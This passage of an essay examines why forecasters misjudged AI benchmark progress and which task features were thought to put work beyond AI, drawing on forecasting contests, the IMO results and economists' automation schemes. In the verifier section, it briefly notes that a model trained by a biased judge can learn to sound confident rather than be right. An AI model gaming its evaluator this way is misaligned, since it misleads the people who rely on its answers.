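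These effects are a good reason not to take any single date from the surveys literally, and they may account for part of the error in pace. But each respondent used the same answer format for every task, so the format should have shifted all the dates in the same direction. It could perhaps double a forecast, which isn't enough to turn three years into 27, and it doesn't explain why researchers expected AI to wire a house before solving a Millennium problem.

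## Why did forecasters misjudge AI test scores?

Anyone can check a forecast of a benchmark score against the actual score, whereas people can argue about whether a robot folds laundry as well as shop staff do. Forecasting contests also reward accuracy, and some collect forecasters' written reasons, which can help show whether a bad comparison caused the errors.

### From 7% to 50% in a year

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website where people win money for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from American high school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two tested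 vision.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Participants considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. They may have seemed more certain than they were, because Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range they could enter. The prizes were also small. But Steinhardt paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and that group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50%.

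The difficulty of the problems for people probably had some influence on forecasters. Most college-educated adults would get well under half of the MATH problems right, and the computer science students who tried them scored between 40% and 90%. Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind crowd expected AI to reach 52% by 2025, partly because most people would score below 50%. Barnett (2021) asked users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, a similar question in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The best score as of January 1, 2025 was 94.8%.

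The evidence about AI itself was just as discouraging, though. The best model in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. The test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and they thought substantial progress would take better algorithms. One experienced forecaster who expected even less than the crowd cited the 6.9% score and said the problems seemed extremely challenging. Someone who knew nothing about how people do on MATH could easily have made the same low forecast.

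Google's Minerva model achieved the 50.3%, which Google published on the day the forecasts were due. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and gave whichever answer came up most often over many attempts. The earlier results came from models that did not reason in steps, so they were a poor guide to models that did.

Earlier benchmarks would have been a better guide in this case. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means models score too high for the test to tell them apart. Benchmarks in general may saturate more slowly, since one on which models never improve is unlikely to become a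 leading benchmark.

Forecasters in 2021 also had no clear record of underestimating AI. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited in a review by Open Philanthropy, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

A year later Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He looked at past trends and listed ways to raise the MATH score, such as training on more data or prompting models to reason better. He then guessed how much each would add. The MATH score turned out to be 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly above his median for that test. Two good forecasts could be luck, but he made them by studying the target tasks rather than relying on a comparison task.

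### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear risk (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They worked in teams, tried to persuade each other, and could win prizes for good arguments.

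The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
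| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad forecasts are the easiest to judge because an AI would either win a gold medal by 2025 or not. Superforecasters put the chance at about 1 in 43. Forecasts of test scores are harder to judge because a score can take many values, so even a good forecaster may give a fairly low probability to the one that occurs.

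Hadshar quotes many of the teams' written reasons, but these mostly answer broader questions, such as when advanced AI would arrive, so they are indirect evidence about the test-score forecasts. They do show how participants thought about AI. None of the quoted arguments compares an AI with a student. The closest is one team's remark that "the challenging level of individual tasks" would make it very hard for one system to do several of them, but the team did not say whether it meant challenging for people or for AI.

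Forecasters who expected slow progress relied more on history, pointing out that AI had been around for about 75 years and that optimistic predictions had often failed. This argument is based on the record of earlier forecasts and doesn't involve a comparison task. Others thought that making models larger would stop working, or that most human behavior isn't recorded anywhere that a model could learn from.

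One team granted that AI had advanced faster than experts predicted in particular fields, but added that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) People lacked this caution when they took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. If forecasters applied the same caution to test scores, it may have made them too pessimistic, because the language models of 2022 were already improving at many subjects at once.

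Some errors were unrelated to how hard a task was. Early in the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because they had not anticipated Minerva's result. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Both groups also expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted the cost would pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect labs to spend little will predict low scores, even if they understand the test perfectly.

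Participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tons among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to predict change therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

### What the olympiad gold showed

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for gold. The 2022 forecasts of this event were clearly too low, but it is uncertain how much the result should have changed anyone's view of AI's mathematical ability.

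*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that AI results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad taught us very little. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates their difficulty on a scale where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's specialized AlphaProof system solved one rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 Google announced that a language model had solved one rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad.

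Even a model with no new mathematical ability had a good chance of winning gold on these problems. If the contest had included a second hard problem, the models might have missed gold without being any worse at mathematics. Before the contest, Epoch noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that the baseline was already high, and warned that an AI might get gold by grinding through the easier problems.

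Epoch did see a gain in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. OpenAI presented the result as more significant in its announcement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes. It argued that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to check automatically, so a model can't learn to write them just from being told whether its final answer is right. OpenAI also noted that the best human contestants take about 1 minute on a MATH problem and about 100 minutes on an olympiad problem.

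Both sides relied partly on how hard the problems are for people, Epoch through Chen's ratings and OpenAI through solving times. The problem rated 5 shows why this is risky. People can solve it by noticing that one line must cover a side of a triangle, which reduces the general case to a small one. But no publicly available model solved it in a separate test, and the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to make the same step. Chen's rating made it the least impressive of the five solutions, but it may have been the clearest improvement on earlier models. Epoch suspects the models just needed more time to think.

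Before the contest, some traders on prediction markets used the USAMO as their comparison task. On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one pointed out that leading language models scored below 5% on it. It is hard to think of a better choice, since the two contests have the same format and similar difficulty. But the low scores came from models tested in March, and Epoch wrote at the time that minor improvements might be enough for them to solve many of the problems. Traders on another market lowered their odds from 50% to about 26% in the week before the announcement because they had heard of no lab attempting the olympiad.

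Mathematicians doubted that the medal meant much for research. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that, as a new Cambridge student with an olympiad gold, he "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". His experience is a good reason not to treat olympiad problems and research as equivalent. But new students and AI systems learn in different ways, so it is weak evidence of how soon an AI would go from one to the other. OpenAI published its system's computer-checked proof for the Navier-Stokes problem 14 months after the medal.

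### A survey that was nearly right

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the starting code scores 0 and the standard set by human experts is 1.

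| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

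The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this overstates the forecasters' accuracy because it combines two groups whose errors offset each other. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it.

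Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, so as a group they judged their own uncertainty well. They had an easier job than the participants in 2022, since they were forecasting only a year ahead. They were also an unusual group, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly from its own followers. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

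Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, which were the furthest off. Some mentioned how hard they expected the benchmark to be and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. They may have been thinking of how hard the tasks are for people, although Epoch doesn't report that they made this comparison. Many respondents thought that labs would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny, and they were wrong about that.

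OSWorld is a clearer case of forecasters relying on a poor comparison. Those who expected low scores reasoned that language models struggle with images and that using a computer requires understanding what is on the screen. But a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen, so performance on other visual tasks was a weaker guide to OSWorld scores than it seemed. The actual score is hard to compare with the forecast because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

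Epoch's own analyst misjudged FrontierMath by relying on how hard its problems are for humans. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The analyst had expected models to solve most of the graduate problems, and so thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%. The levels didn't separate the problems that AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. Relying on human difficulty made the forecast too high in this case, but it probably made forecasts for MATH too low.

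### Extrapolating the test's own scores

A forecaster can avoid comparison tasks by extending the trend in past results on the target task. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple formula that extrapolated the current trend. The median of their forecasts was substantially more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula.

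This finding covers all 38 questions that had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. A formula that always predicted no change also did better than individual forecasters, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The same formula would have done very badly on MATH scores, so the tournament doesn't show that extrapolation beats human judgment on AI benchmarks.

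Scores are also hard to extrapolate because equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally difficult and the ability-difficulty model holds. If an AI's ability rises by 0.7, a score of 2% becomes 4%, a score of 50% becomes 67%, and a score of 90% becomes 95%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may conclude that progress is slow, even though the same improvement would look much larger in the middle of the scale. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve of score against ability less steep.

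Some AI Digest respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which had reached 72% after o3, to climb quickly to around 90% because scores on other benchmarks had done so. It stopped at 80.9%, and Epoch is unsure why. Flawed questions probably account for only 5 to 10 percentage points of the gap to 100%.

Extrapolating from past FrontierMath scores would have given a forecast for 2026 that was much too low, because progress sped up. The best score rose from about 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 0.78 on the ability scale. The same gain in 2026 would have brought it to 60% by the end of the year. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch's best score for o3 was only 18.7%. Using 18.7% as the starting point would have raised the forecast to 67%. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026.

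Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which they can predict without comparing tasks. The median AI Digest respondent expected three leading companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure. If forecasters make similar errors about revenue and test scores, part of the cause is probably a general failure to expect such fast growth.

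### The record in 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI in 2026. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI's time horizon at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the best AI completes with 80% success, and it was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

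Those expert and superforecaster medians imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The jump was partly due to timing, because the starting figure covered only models METR had already tested. Still, AI had almost reached the forecast levels with more than seven months to go.

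Superforecasters were no longer more skeptical than experts. They expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Since the panel's first survey in 2025, both groups had raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, superforecasters more than experts.

In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Two of Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI passed that within months. He had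 also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% a year before that. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed to be on track.

Todd blames two mistakes in how he extended trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

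Todd's forecast about research mathematics also involved a comparison. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas. But he also expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% only in 2030, so his prediction would probably have been too late even if he had assumed that AI would master both kinds of problem at the same time.

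## Which features of a task have been said to put it beyond AI?

Forecasters who distrust comparisons between single tasks can sort tasks into kinds and ask which kinds AI can't do. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to sort them. Each still assumes that tasks that share a feature, such as a need for creativity, will be beyond AI for the same reason.

Three tasks show how these schemes differ: proving a new theorem, wiring a house and writing a legal brief (a lawyer's written argument to a court). By late 2026 AI had proved many new theorems, and no robot was known to have wired a house. Language models can draft a brief, but people disagree about whether they do it well enough to replace a lawyer.

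### Routine and non-routine work

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why employers who adopted computers also hired more graduates. Their explanation depended on whether a task is *routine*, meaning that a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A bookkeeper's calculations are routine in this sense, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line.

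The economists called a task non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them. They relied on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver can't list the rules for handling city traffic, so a programmer can't code them. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. On this account, the obstacle is that someone has to write down the rules, so any method that doesn't need written rules should remove it.

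The scheme explained the past well. Autor and colleagues scored American jobs by how much of each kind of work they involved, on a scale where the average in 1960 was 50. By 1998 the average for routine mental work had fallen to 44, and that for non-routine analysis had risen to 59. The industries that adopted computers fastest also made this shift fastest.

Autor and colleagues gave driving in city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check as examples of non-routine tasks, but within ten years engineers had made good progress on both by collecting data instead of writing rules. They also classed legal writing and forming hypotheses as non-routine, and expected computers to help the people who did this work, not replace them. But they were describing the computers of their time. They wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present", and mentioned in a footnote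 that neural networks were under development.

### Problems thought to need general intelligence

In the 1980s, computer scientists called a problem *AI-complete* if solving it would take artificial general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, which are linked so that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Common examples of AI-complete problems were understanding language, seeing, and coping with unexpected events in the real world.

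The reasoning was that all these tasks need common sense. To translate "the box was in the pen", for example, a program has to know that a writing pen is too small to hold a box. A program with enough common sense to translate anything would supposedly have enough for everything else.

Computer scientists can prove that NP-complete problems are linked, by showing how to turn one into another. Nobody had such a proof for translation and driving, so AI-completeness was an extreme form of the assumption that tasks are linked, much like Hofstadter's belief that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess.

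In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) report that neural networks had cut the error rate on a large set of labeled photographs from over 30% in 2010 to under 3%, compared with roughly 5% for people. Facebook was already using other neural networks for more than 4.5 billion translations a day. The networks that labeled photographs could not translate, and neither kind could drive a car.

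*Perfect* translation may still require general intelligence, but no imperfect translator could count as evidence against that claim, and a forecaster usually wants to know when AI will be good enough to use.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne made the best-known forecast of this kind, in *The Future of Employment*. They thought the distinction between routine and non-routine work was no longer a good guide to what could be automated. They argued that, with enough data, almost any task could already be automated unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks".

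In 2013, Frey and Osborne named three obstacles to automation. The first was perception and manipulation. Robots struggled to identify objects in clutter, handle irregular ones and recover after dropping something. The second was creativity. Frey and Osborne thought a computer could easily produce novelty, but that programmers couldn't state clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable. The third was social intelligence, as in negotiation, persuasion and care, which draws on common sense that people find hard to put into words. They expected jobs that depend heavily on any of these to be safe for "the next decade or two", or until some time between 2023 and 2033.

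Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical program to predict the labels from nine ratings in a US government database, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and applied it to 702 occupations. Occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70% made up 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47% of jobs would disappear, since wages, laws and public opinion also affect what employers automate.

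Given two occupations whose labels it had not seen, one that the researchers had labeled automatable and one that they hadn't, the program ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. But this only tests whether the researchers' opinions were consistent, not whether they were correct.

Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 4.7% probability of automation, lawyers 3.5% and electricians 15%. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which would mean that AI replaces electricians before mathematicians. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 made the same mistake when they expected AI to wire a house before it solved a Millennium problem. But the 4.7% is for automating a mathematician's whole job, and AI can prove theorems without doing all of it.

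The scores also gave little weight to the manipulation bottleneck. Occupations in the high-risk group needed more manual dexterity on average than those in the low-risk group (36 versus 22), but less originality (32 versus 51). An electrician's helper, who also works with tools in cramped spaces but does less planning and negotiating, had a 74% chance of automation. Dishwashers had a 77% chance, although in 2026 language models controlling a simulated robot hardly ever got a dish into the rack.

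Frey and Osborne partly answered this by pointing out that engineers can change the task. A warehouse company avoided the robot navigation problem by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. Builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where conditions barely vary. A machine that installs cables in identical wall panels would automate much of an electrician's work, even if it couldn't wire an existing house. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether the target task is the work as people do it now or the result they want from it.

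### The 2023 revision

Frey and Osborne reconsidered each bottleneck ten years later, after the release of GPT-4, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought AI could potentially do any social task that people can do remotely, although meeting in person would still matter for building trust. AI could also do creative work that recombines existing ideas, they thought, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. Unstructured physical work still seemed beyond AI.

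They expected larger models to change little, because developers had already used much of the available text, training was expensive, and models that learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing tend toward average human ability. In their view, language models compete "with average human talent rather than with superstars".

The 2026 proofs of the Navier-Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only recombine known techniques. A proof can still be described as a recombination, particularly when people had already made progress on the problem, but then recombination can produce results that the best mathematicians had failed to reach, and it is no longer much of a limit.

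The revision did better on physical work, except on driverless vehicles. Frey and Osborne expected these to stay mostly in controlled settings such as mines and warehouses for the time being, though they noted trials of robot taxis. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that driverless cars and trucks were already on the road and that the cars were much safer than human drivers.

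### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, had meanwhile asked which tasks suit machine learning, where a program learns from examples. Because it doesn't need written rules, they thought extrapolating from earlier automation would be misleading. They listed eight criteria. A suitable task:

- has well-defined inputs and outputs
- has plenty of digital examples
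- gives clear feedback on whether a goal has been met
- needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense or background knowledge
- needs no detailed explanation of the decision
- tolerates some errors
- doesn't change quickly
- needs no special dexterity or mobility

By these criteria, they judged that machine learning could help lawyers sort documents but would have much more trouble developing a winning legal strategy. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, 2018) reports applying the full set of questions to 18,156 tasks. Most occupations included some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few occupations were fully automatable.

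The criteria conflict when applied to proving theorems. A proof needs a long chain of reasoning and can't contain errors, so the task fails two of them. But it meets the criterion of clear feedback, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell explained why that might matter more. They treated chess and Go as exceptions to the rule about reasoning because a computer can simulate those games quickly and perfectly, generating millions of examples for itself. They also expected some creative tasks to become automatable if a computer could evaluate the solutions. Software had already designed a heat exchanger that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design.

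The criterion about errors turned out to be misleading when a computer can check the answer. A system whose proofs are usually wrong can still deliver a correct one if a checker rejects the wrong ones.

### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Rock, Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure designed for chatbots. The researchers call a task *exposed* if a language model, or software built on one, could greatly reduce the time it takes a person. According to The Decoder, the threshold was a 50% reduction, and people and GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks. The researchers estimated that around 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that 19% could see at least half affected.

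*GPTs are GPTs* found high exposure in jobs that rely on writing and programming, and lower exposure in jobs that rely on science and critical thinking. Exposure covers both helping a worker and replacing one. Mathematicians were an exception and ranked among the most exposed occupations. The ratings reflect the models of early 2023, because the instructions to the raters described models like those in ChatGPT at the time. People have since used the ratings to forecast what later models could do, which was not their purpose.

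Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, discusses a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the estimate that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed that 23% of these would be worth automating, a figure taken from a study of computer vision, so AI would affect 4.6% of tasks. With cost savings of about 15% on those tasks, economic output would grow by roughly 0.7% over ten years. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for slightly better versions of existing chatbots, but thinks that over ten years AI will learn many tasks outside that exposed 20%.

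Erdil also argued in March 2025 that requiring scientific skill should make a task *easier* to automate in the long run, partly because of the evolutionary account of difficulty. AI's progress in mathematics since then fits this view.

### Closed domains and training data

Narayanan prefers to distinguish closed domains such as chess, where someone can write down all the rules, from open ones. In an open domain, such as law, medicine or running a company, a situation nobody planned for can always arise.

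IBM's Watson shows how success at one task can mislead a forecaster about another. After it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a New York cancer center began using it to help with diagnosis and treatment, drawing on 600,000 medical reports and 1.5 million patient records and trials. In 2013 Frey and Osborne cited this as evidence that computers were already taking over diagnostic work. But Narayanan gives Watson as an example of failure in real-world use. Unlike a quiz question, which is short and has a known answer, a patient's illness may not match the records.

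Research mathematics is hard to classify as open or closed. Its fixed rules of proof suggest that it is closed, but mathematicians also have to decide what is worth proving and invent concepts for it. In January 2026, Narayanan classed scientific research as open and called it "still very much unsolved" for AI. If people can change a task's category once AI has done it, for example by calling mathematics closed after the proofs of that autumn, then no result can count against the categories and they can't help anyone forecast.

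Another explanation is that AI is good at whatever it has the most examples of. This fits the contrast between language models, which had the web to learn from, and robots, which had no comparable record of how hands move. If it is right, legal briefs should be easy for AI, since lawyers have written an enormous number of them, and house wiring should be hard.

The data account works less well for new theorems. No one can collect examples of proofs that mathematicians haven't found, and Frey and Osborne's view that models tend toward average ability rested on data. They considered whether AI could generate its own examples, and noted that DeepMind had trained AlphaFold partly on its own predictions. But AlphaFold first needed a large public collection of known protein structures, and researchers had found that training language models on their own output could permanently damage them. The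 damage is less serious if something can separate good output from bad.

### How a verifier trains a model

A verifier is a procedure that quickly and reliably checks whether an answer is right. It lets developers train a model by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, the verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Nobody has to supply a solution, so the model can become better than the people whose writing it first learned from.

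Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts. If it tries 64 times, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and the verifier will pick out the success. But if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 64 tries will produce nothing to learn from 99% of the time. A verifier therefore helps only with problems the model can already solve occasionally, so developers need to start with easier problems.

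Suppose there is no verifier, only a judge who approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the 5 right answers get 4.5 approvals on average and the 95 wrong ones get 9.5, so about two-thirds of the approved answers are wrong. If the judge's mistakes were random, training could still work, because a right answer is nine times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. But judges' mistakes usually follow a pattern. If a judge tends to approve confident answers, the model can learn to sound confident rather than to be right.

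Mathematics and programming have good verifiers, since Lean can check a proof and tests can check code, but a legal brief has no comparable verifier. A court may take months to rule, the result also depends on the facts and the other side's arguments, and no one can repeat the case with a different brief. Narayanan points out that a chess program learns from instant, reliable results, while nothing can grade practice briefs that way.

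Software can still check parts of a legal brief. Frey and Osborne pointed out that a program can check whether a reference exists by searching for it, so invented sources are a fixable problem. AI could therefore become reliable at citing cases well before it can reliably argue from them.

A task can be hard for AI to learn by trial and error, even when the results are easy to check, if each attempt is slow or dangerous. In house wiring, for example, an electrician can test a circuit with a meter in seconds, but installing it takes hours and a mistake can cause a fire. A robot can practice safely in a simulation, but this helps only to the extent that the simulated cables and walls behave like real ones.

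### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Narayanan suggested only that a lack of verifiers might limit AI reasoning. The best evidence for this came later in 2026, when AI made large advances in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. The best score on FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check, more than doubled in nine months, and both Millennium proofs passed a check in Lean.

This evidence has a weakness, because mathematics also requires no physical skill and has plenty of written material to learn from. A proof that passes a check in Lean doesn't show how the system learned to find it. OpenAI's agents found the Navier-Stokes proof before they wrote and checked it in Lean, so the checker may have played little part in the search.

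The best evidence against this view is that two experimental models wrote correct olympiad proofs in 2025, even though such proofs are hard to check automatically. If a model can learn to write a sound argument of several pages without a perfect verifier, it might learn to write a sound legal argument too. But mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid, whereas good lawyers may disagree about a brief. The models may also have carried over skills from problems with checkable answers.

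Other results show that a verifier doesn't guarantee success. A program that draws steaming mugs can record how many it drew, so developers could generate any number of counting questions with correct answers. Yet visual errors still made up most of the mistakes on Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Perhaps developers have had little reason to train models on such questions, since few customers need this kind of counting.

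Language models also learned to write good school essays by 2023, although no program can reliably mark an essay, so the lack of a verifier evidently doesn't stop AI from becoming competent. That lack may make it harder for AI to surpass the best people, because imitation and human approval are weaker guides at that level. On this view, AI should write briefs as well as an ordinary lawyer long before it writes them better than the best lawyers. If experienced judges who weren't told who wrote each brief soon came to prefer AI's briefs to those of leading lawyers, that would be good evidence against the verifier account.

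### Three tasks under every scheme

The table shows how hard the three tasks should be for AI under each scheme. The percentages are Frey and Osborne's for the matching occupations. Autor and colleagues classed legal writing themselves. Most of the other entries are judgments based on the schemes' definitions, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | Proving a theorem | Wiring a house | Writing a legal brief |
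|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work (2003) | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| AI-complete problems (1980s) | Unclear | Hard | Hard |
| Three bottlenecks (2013) | Hard (4.7%) | Hard (15%) | Hard (3.5%) |
| Suitability for machine learning (2017) | Mixed | Hard | Mostly hard |
| Exposure to language models (2023) | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Revised bottlenecks (2023) | Hard | Hard | Partly easy |
| Closed or open domain | Easy, if closed | Hard | Hard |
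| Training data | Mixed | Hard | Easy |
| Verifier | Easy | Mixed | Hard to do better than people |
| **Result by late 2026** | **Done** | **No known case** | **Can draft; quality disputed** |

Nearly every scheme predicts that wiring a house is hard for AI, so that task can't show which scheme is best. The schemes disagree most about proving theorems. The verifier account predicts this task correctly, as does the closed-domain account if mathematics counts as closed, but both versions of the bottlenecks predict it incorrectly. The exposure ratings are consistent with the outcome, although they measured how much time AI could save a mathematician, not whether it could find a proof alone.

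Whether AI can write a legal brief depends on the standard. If a usable draft is enough, the data account and the exposure ratings were right. If AI has to replace the judgment of a good lawyer, Narayanan thought in January 2026 that it was still far from doing so, which would favor the schemes that class the task as hard. There is no quick way to mark a brief, which makes the dispute difficult to settle and the task difficult to train on.

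### Forecasts or descriptions?

Erdil argues that people who classify tasks usually assume that later AI systems will be better at things similar to what AI can already do. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Economists in the late 2010s described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, shortly before it began to produce text and pictures.

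This criticism fits the 2023 revision well, as it does the forecasts that people have built on the exposure ratings. It is less fair to *The Future of Employment*. Erdil quotes Frey and Osborne as saying that computers depend on a programmer's rules, but they went on to argue that learning from data was already extending automation well beyond such rules. Their forecast included a mechanism and a rough date, and was wrong about which bottleneck would last longest.

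Autor and colleagues mostly explained what had already happened, as they acknowledged. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell limited their criteria to the kind of machine learning that was dominant in 2017. But their remark about solutions that a computer can evaluate was a prediction, made before any language model could do serious mathematics, and it has proved more accurate than most of their list.

The verifier account is also easier to apply in advance than the others. Before any AI has attempted a task, a forecaster can write down how someone would check an answer, how long that would take, how often the check would be wrong and what each attempt would cost. It's much harder to say beforehand whether a task needs creativity or common sense, and people have often decided that a task didn't need them after a machine had done it.

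## Do AI abilities rise together?

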